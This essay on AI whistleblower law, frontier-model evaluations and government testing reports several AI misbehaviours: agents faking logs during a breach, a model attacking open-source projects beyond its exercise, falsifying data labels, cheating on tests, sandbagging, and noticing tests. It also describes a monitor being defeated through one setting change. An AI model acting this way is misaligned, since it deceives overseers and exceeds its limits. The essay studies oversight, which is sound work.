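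OpenAI dismissed another safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornography on ChatGPT. CNN (2026) reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. SB 53 would not have protected her objection to the product, since pornography is not a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 might have protected her if she had reported a breach of a child-protection law. Without a violation, her best chance would have been a law like New York's, and she would still have had to persuade a court that adult mode posed a specific danger to public health or safety.

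The hardest case involves Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whose dismissal by OpenAI became public on 1 October. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they broke its rules on sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). They allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The three deny wrongdoing and say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

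If OpenAI's account is right, SB 53 probably does not help the researchers, because a private safety organisation is not on the law's list of recipients, however serious the danger or expert its staff. If the researchers' account is right, they may have a claim, because the law protects warnings to managers and safety researchers are the employees most likely to be covered. But they would have to show that they had warned of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the frontier law, and not just that they were outspoken about safety in general. If they showed this, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI.

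*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's pause on its model in place until independent oversight existed. The letter does not give staff any new rights.

An OpenAI employee who knew about the Hugging Face breach in July might have had a stronger claim than any of these people. California officials later decided the breach did not meet the threshold for an incident report, but the law protects an employee who reasonably believes the company has failed to file a required report, even if that belief is wrong. The agents had faked logs, so an employee could reasonably have thought the clause on deceiving the developer applied. An employee who warned of the danger before the breach would have had a weaker case, because no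 incident had yet occurred and a catastrophe would have been harder to foresee.

### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. The cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 items of information, and gave a range where the evidence was unclear.

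Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. Four received death threats. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, though many also had other motives, and at least a third seemed to hold a grudge. Only four (13%) sought anonymity. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone to outsiders by their final report. This fits a common pattern in which employees turn to outsiders after managers fail to act.

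Beri and Baker acknowledge serious limits in their sample. It contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in exposing something, so it omits people who gave up or whom nobody believed. The figure for anonymity is almost certainly too low, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dismissal makes a better news story, or too low, because an employer who punishes someone early enough may prevent the case from becoming known.

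The sample is also small. If 17 of 30 people suffered retaliation, the true rate among all the cases on those lists could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common even when the whistleblower was right, but it cannot show how often an AI company would retaliate or whether a particular law would prevent it.

### What a reward would be worth

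The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker report that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though some of those cases might have come to light anyway. They also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether money weakens moral motives.

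Most tips to the SEC earn no award. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people. These figures suggest that fewer than one tip in a few hundred leads to a payment, but they don't give an exact rate because awards often relate to tips from earlier years.

SB 53 offers no rewards. If California copied the SEC's percentages, a $1 million penalty, the most it can impose for one violation of the frontier law, would pay:

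10% x $1 million = $100,000

30% x $1 million = $300,000

Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, so the reward would have replaced 5% to 15% of it. An employee who saw only a one-in-four chance of a penalty would value the reward at $25,000 to $75,000. The SEC would pay nothing in this case because its rules require penalties of more than $1 million.

An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. With rewards set at 10% to 30% of the penalty, the maximum penalty would have produced a reward of $1 million to $3 million. To pay a $2 million reward, a state would need a penalty of $6.7 million at the 30% rate or $20 million at the 10% rate.

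Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty, because they give up unusually lucrative careers. But the reward has to stay below the penalty, or an employee and a company could arrange a violation and split the profit. A reward from a $1 million penalty therefore could not replace $2 million of equity. Requiring the employer to restore lost equity would help someone in Kokotajlo's position more than a bounty would, and it would not depend on the state winning a case. It would not help someone like Coxon, who gave up the equity by resigning.

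### Trade secrets, false alarms and candour

A whistleblower's report, like a company's incident report, can leak dangerous details. That risk is a good reason to limit who may receive confidential details, as SB 53 does by naming officials and people inside the company. It is a weaker reason to punish an employee for calling the attorney general, since employees can usually describe a danger without handing over the model.

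A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like ordinary whistleblower law, it does not cover reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation. Congress could close this gap by extending the protection to reports of serious public dangers.

Some reports will be wrong, and some will come from people who hold a grudge or want to avoid being dismissed. An employee who expects to lose a job could file a warning first and then call the dismissal retaliation. The company could defeat that claim with good records of the earlier problems, but it would have to meet the higher standard of proof. A grudge does not make a report false, however. Many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker describe had one, and all of them had exposed something real.

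The belief standard determines how many mistaken reports the law protects. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argues that a "good faith" test would be simpler for employees than "reasonable cause", according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. Employees know whether their fears are honest but may not know whether a judge would call them reasonable. Under a good faith test, however, officials would receive more honest but poorly founded warnings. That seems manageable in an industry with so few large developers, as long as someone has time to read the reports. Critics quoted by Beri and Baker say that the SEC has just 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year.

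Rewards give people an added incentive to invent reports, but a false report earns a reward only if it leads to a penalty. Beri and Baker argue that what matters is how often false tips succeed, not how many arrive. If regulators regularly fined innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law.

One objection to whistleblower laws is that managers will share less if any colleague might report what they learn. Safety research depends on people circulating tentative worries and embarrassing test results, and a company could respond to these laws by restricting who sees them. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens in AI companies.

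Dismissals can also make the remaining employees less candid. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the three researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues. The researchers wrote that staff had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal until that week (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The researchers have an obvious interest in making this claim. OpenAI called their conduct a significant "breach of trust" and denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

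Protecting internal reports is the best answer to the worry about candour, because it lets an employee go to a manager first without giving up legal protection. California's anonymous channel is meant to make internal reporting easier, but LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if few people can use the channel. SB 53 does not forbid companies from trying to identify the author. An identified employee may also lose a retaliation claim, because the claim requires reasonable cause, while using the channel requires only a good-faith belief.

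## What evaluators need before release, and what their tests can show

Incident reporting and whistleblowing depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem. Outside evaluators can look for dangers nobody there has noticed. How much they find depends on what the developer lets them see and how long they have to test.

### What each kind of access is for

Access has at least seven parts, and a developer can grant some without the others.

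| Access | Question it helps to answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | What can a user get the finished product to do? | Little that customers won't soon see |
| A version without safeguards | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A more dangerous model, if someone steals it or the login details |
| Reasoning records | Why did the model act as it did, and did it suspect a test? | Material that rivals could use to imitate the model |
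| Model internals | Is the model hiding an ability, and how easily does further training undo its safeguards? | The weights, usually the company's most valuable secret |
| Company documents | Did the company do what its safety framework promises? | Security weaknesses, release plans and possible evidence for lawsuits |
| Staff interviews | How do people make decisions in practice? | Know-how that nobody has written down |
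| Time | Do the first results hold up under closer study? | Staff hours and perhaps a later release |

Whether a model looks dangerous can depend on whether the evaluator gets a version without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model it released in September, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. Counting those refusals as correct raises the score to 90%. The experts' benchmark was 80%, so an evaluator who could only query the model could not tell whether it knew more than the experts. A version trained not to refuse would remove most of that doubt. CAISI says developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

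Reasoning records are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore had to compare Astra with an older model, GPT-5.5, on how often each suspected it was being tested. Customers usually get only summaries of the reasoning, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

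Evaluators can learn things about a company from documents and interviews that no test of its model can show. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A company could pass a compliance review with a very weak framework. Interviews can reveal problems that staff have not told their managers about, though staff may censor themselves if they expect managers to hear what they said.

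Outsiders who hold sensitive information are a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. One precaution is to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and devices. Another is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that lets evaluators run tests without seeing the model's weights and keeps the developer from seeing the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

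### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators start with a specific way the model could cause harm. In one UK AISI test, the threat is an attacker who is already inside a company's network and wants to take over the rest of it.

The evaluators then turn the threat into tasks whose results a computer can check. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It also uses smaller puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text.

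Small design mistakes can spoil a task. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some versions of its model had guessed that each question had a single right answer, from a setting on the test computer whose name contained "single_true". Models may also have seen the answers to public tests during training. Astra scored 100% on a public set of 41 known flaws in browser software, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built another set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Someone also has to read the records of what the model did, because a model can reach the right result by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability.

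The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do. They improve the instructions, supply tools and let the model work for longer, usually up to a set number of tokens. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens for each of its smaller tasks so that it can compare models over time, and that this understates what the newest models can do. It allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks, where performance was still rising at the limit. A reported failure therefore shows only that the model failed with the tools and token limit it was given.

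A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison. UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its smaller tasks and used estimates for the rest. In a virology test cited by OpenAI, 36 experts averaged 22% and Astra scored 56%. This is strong evidence that Astra can answer hard questions about laboratory problems, but weaker evidence that it could help a beginner do the work, which also takes equipment and practice.

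Finally, the evaluators write up the design, results and limits of their tests. The public may see only the developer's summary at first. UK AISI's findings on Astra appeared in OpenAI's report on 3 September, more than three weeks before the institute published a separate account.

### What governments have found

The American and British institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024. According to AISI's publication list, the report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November and the one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The institutes tested both models before release, but the public could already use them by the time the results were published.

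The British results from 2026 are much more detailed. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over all of "The Last Ones", a simulated network, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment.

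AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether it could break into a well-defended bank. In May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also taken over "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

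UK AISI tested what Astra would do as well as what it could do. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked open-source software projects, sometimes using false identities. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs, but that is still a high rate for a model that may carry out millions of tasks.

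CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Its most detailed public reports appear to be about Chinese open-weight models. In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had similar overall abilities to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. Such comparisons help officials judge how far behind China is, but they come too late to influence a release.

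### Whether a finding has changed a release

Government testers have led companies to repair safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them.

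UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But when it tested two models released six months apart, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's.

It is harder to find a government result that delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI published UK AISI's findings about the software attacks on the day it released Astra, and did not say in its report that it had changed the model because of them. The biggest changes followed the company's own tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. That level calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, extended its monitoring, and paused any internal work that did not meet the new rules.

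On the public record, government tests have improved safeguards but have not stopped a launch. That record is incomplete, because a developer that postponed a model after a confidential briefing might never say so.

### How many runs are enough

A model can respond differently each time it gets the same task, so evaluators repeat their tests. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs will miss the behaviour completely is:

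chance of missing it = (1 - p)^n

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, evaluators who test 500 runs have about a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need about 3,000 runs (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000.

Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 500 runs would have had about a 43% chance of missing this. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 500 runs would have been more than enough to detect the problem. As models improve, evaluators need larger tests to find the failures that remain.

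A rare failure can still happen often once a model is widely used. If customers gave a model a million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 failures daily. After 500 runs with no failures, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.6%, which would still allow up to about 6,000 failures a day at that volume. The 2 failures in 500 runs that UK AISI recorded with clearer instructions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

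The formula also assumes that evaluators recognise every failure they see. If they catch only half, they need about 6,000 runs instead of 3,000. Evaluators also learn little about how the model behaves in a different task by repeating one task 3,000 times.

Long tasks make large samples expensive. Running 3,000 attempts on a simulated network, at 100 million tokens each, would use 300 billion tokens. If a million tokens cost $5, testing one question about one model would cost $1.5 million.

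Evaluators can learn more from limited resources in several ways. They can design situations that tempt the model to misbehave, which makes the behaviour common enough to study. UK AISI did this by making it look as if internet access had been left on. Such tests show that a model can behave badly, but not how often it will do so for ordinary users. UK AISI has also released a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their results, which would at least let readers see their assumptions.

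Developers can also test a model by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of 500 tasks would have had about a 73% chance of missing this kind of behaviour entirely. Few outside evaluators have this many real tasks, so they would need the developer's help to run a similar test.

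### Short testing windows and levels of assurance

Apollo had three days with Astra, but only two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. UK AISI, which also had limited time, found that Astra had abilities that might help it avoid monitoring, but could not finish testing whether the model would be harder to monitor while working as an agent.

Three days is very little time to test a model that can work on one problem for more than a day. When OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, it took 29 hours to succeed against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 against the official release. The whole test took 41 hours, so an outside team with three days could not have run it twice in a row.

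Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state how much confidence it can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which cover the company as well as the model:

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, reasoning records, some documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
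| 2, moderate | Months | Versions with all safeguards removed, some internals, test logs, decision records, wider interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
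| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Apollo had three days, less than even the lowest level calls for. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026, but it estimated that they might be ready in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

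Audit costs are very uncertain but look small next to developers' revenue. A $1 million audit would equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold. A shortage of qualified auditors is probably the greater obstacle. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that already assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. That does not make the levels less useful, and their main benefit may be to stop companies from describing a three-week test as proof of safety.

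### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's underlying tendencies, good or bad. That seems right, because the 17 false labels in 10,000 runs measure how Astra behaves when its reasoning often mentions a possible test.

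Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Astra sometimes noticed errors in UK AISI's simulated internet, and it may have attacked the software projects because it correctly concluded that they were fake. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then went beyond their instructions. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss an attack just because the model thought the target was fake.

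A model could also deliberately do badly on a test to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can sandbag, not that it tends to. Still, a low score on a capability test is less reassuring than it used to be.

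The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair in the replayed coding tasks, it chose the simulated one 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the whole improvement, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

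It is difficult to hide clues that a model is being tested. UK AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Access to a model's internals might eventually reveal suspicions of being tested that the model doesn't write down.

Realism also makes tests less safe. The most convincing test of a hacking agent gives it a real internet connection, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in such a test acted against real people and organisations. Simulating the internet, as the institute did for Astra, avoids that danger but gives the model more clues that it is being tested.

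### Changes after the test

Developers keep training a model while outsiders are testing it. A month after UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, it reported on a newer version of the same model. The new version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The first result is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because with only ten attempts each, two equally able models could differ by at least that much, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. A government relying on the first report would have had outdated information within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed.

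A developer may also change the system around the model by connecting it to new tools, relaxing a filter, or sending some users to a different version. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when an important condition no longer holds. From level 2 upwards, auditors would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that customers are using the model that was tested.

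It is unclear how large a change should trigger a new test. Fully evaluating every update would be impossible with weekly updates and too few testers. A developer could instead run the same short set of tests on each version and call the evaluators back if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. The tests would need to stay secret and change from time to time, or the developer might end up training the model to pass them.

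### Harm before release, and evaluators inside the company

Testing a model just before public release cannot prevent harm it causes earlier, while staff are using or testing it, as happened in the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI now blocks internal use of Astra-based models until they pass behavioral tests, then restricts their use for an initial period. OpenAI runs these checks itself, so outsiders still have to rely on its account of the results.

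*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes putting independent evaluators inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. Regulators of nuclear power, banking and meat production already station inspectors at companies or send them there.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making it much less likely to monitor that activity. METR said this would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying the finished model could not have revealed it, so the pilot is good evidence for giving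 evaluators inside access, although it covered only part of one company's monitoring system.

The second example is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they could ask staff how the company had assembled the data and request fuller records. But they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Evaluators therefore need the right permissions and enough people, as well as access to the site.

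Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously and cover, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it puts on them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the omissions affected their conclusions.

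Companies have some reason to hesitate, because an evaluator in the office may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment, and a court could demand the evaluator's notes. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators can work on company devices and accept a waiting period before joining a competitor, much as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. The legal risk is harder to remove because the assessment is meant to find problems.

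Charnock and colleagues also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would defeat much of the purpose, since the company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to withdraw. It would be better to let the developer delay publication for a fixed period while it repairs a dangerous weakness.

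The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has committed to a continuing arrangement. For now, the companies can decide whom to admit and what to show them. Under the proposal, evaluators who find a serious problem that management does not fix would take it to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if that fails.

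## Who tests for the government, and with what power

An evaluator who reports a serious danger to a government agency achieves little if the agency can neither examine the model nor stop its release. Governments can arrange testing in three ways. Under voluntary access, developers decide whether officials may test a model. Under compulsory access, developers must allow the tests but can release the model whatever the results. Under approval before release, developers cannot release the model until officials agree.

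### The case for each arrangement

Voluntary access is quick to set up because it needs no statute and no legal definition of a frontier model. Developers may also share more, including model versions without safeguards, with testers who cannot punish them. The main objection is that a developer can refuse, and the one with the most worrying model has the strongest reason to. Testers who hope for another invitation may also soften their findings.

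Compulsory access means companies cannot refuse government testing. Officials can also act on imperfect tests, because they do not have to certify the model as safe. However, they might find a serious danger and have no power to stop the company from releasing the model. They would still have some influence, since few companies would want to explain in court why they ignored a written government warning.

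Approval is the only arrangement that protects the public when officials and the developer disagree. But imperfect tests would let some dangerous models through and block some safe ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones:

dangerous models blocked = 80% x 5 = 4

safe models blocked = 10% x 95 = 9.5

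About 70% of the blocked models would be safe, and one dangerous model would reach the public with official approval. Nobody knows the real error rates. Blocking nine safe models might be worthwhile if each dangerous one could kill thousands of people, but a government would have to defend that choice to the companies that built the safe models.

The Trump administration briefly considered an approval process for frontier models. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

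### Executive Order 14409

The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 relies on voluntary access. The order, published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a testing system within 60 days, in consultation with other officials.

The system starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn its model's result.

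Developers can then join a separate voluntary framework. It lets them ask whether a model still in development meets the definition, give the government access to a covered model, and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government gets access to the model up to 30 days before those partners do. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release, and no procedure for cases where the tests find a serious danger.

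Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the label is not voluntary even though access is. He says the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, so a company that declined would probably receive the label only after release.

The government has good reason to classify the benchmark, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published one, and hackers could learn from it which abilities the government fears most. But secrecy prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in the benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* criticises both the classified benchmark and the director's final say.

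The NSA has the expertise for this work because it breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones. It also has an interest in the result, since it could use a powerful hacking model itself, and it may judge the risks differently from an agency that only has to protect hospitals. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

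### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, which would leave out a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

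Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Mills. They said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

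A late review shows officials more accurately what the public will get, but it misses earlier risks. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so limits on staff access in the 30 days before the announcement would have left at least 12 days of use uncovered.

The framework excludes open models, although testing before release matters most for them because developers cannot recall published weights. The exclusion may reassure American open-source developers, but they could release a dangerous model without any federal review.

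The order does not require the government to publish the framework or to keep it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had not published it by 10 September.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the government's AI testing framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the group wants the framework's text, the identities of the participants and the criteria for choosing partners, but not the classified tests. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed very little. In early November the government declined to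 produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secrecy is much harder to justify for the framework than for the benchmark. A hacker would gain little from knowing how a company applies for a review or how officials choose partners, but companies outside the process need those details to decide whether to join. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out this problem before the first briefing.

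### The independence of the federal testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has more experience of testing frontier models than most federal agencies, but the order does not mention it. Its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role. In May the department had announced new agreements for testing models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The details later disappeared from the department's website, according to Rozen, Acharya and Shakil's *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

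In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security (Mahasenan, 2026, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*). A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help criminals, but testers can publish scores without describing methods, as UK AISI did for Mythos Preview. CAISI still reported on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the restriction either had exceptions or did not last. If the exceptions favour reports on foreign models, readers will learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

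By November, officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that this raised concerns about independence. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result, and a federal agency normally answers to the president in some way. The informality is still a problem because Congress cannot easily oversee unwritten instructions. The White House also promotes American AI companies and wants them to beat China's, so it would not welcome a bad result for a leading American model.

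In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a check on the NSA, whose director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would act as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

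This would help catch technical errors, but the centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which would choose the assessors, also contains the NSA. Publishing how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA would make the check more credible without revealing the benchmark.

### Britain's dispute over early access

UK AISI has no legal right to test anyone's model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

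The reason became clearer on 11 October, when the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had now reversed that decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the public account depends heavily on one newspaper.

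The August framework may help explain the request, though no public evidence confirms the link. It gives American officials the first look at a model, and Mills's sources could not say whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. A developer that sent a model to London early might have disrupted that order.

The dispute shows that voluntary access depends on the developer's home government as well as the developer. Britain's access became uncertain and then possible again within weeks, with no change in British law and no formal decision that Britain could appeal. The reversal removed an American objection, but developers still do not have to share anything.

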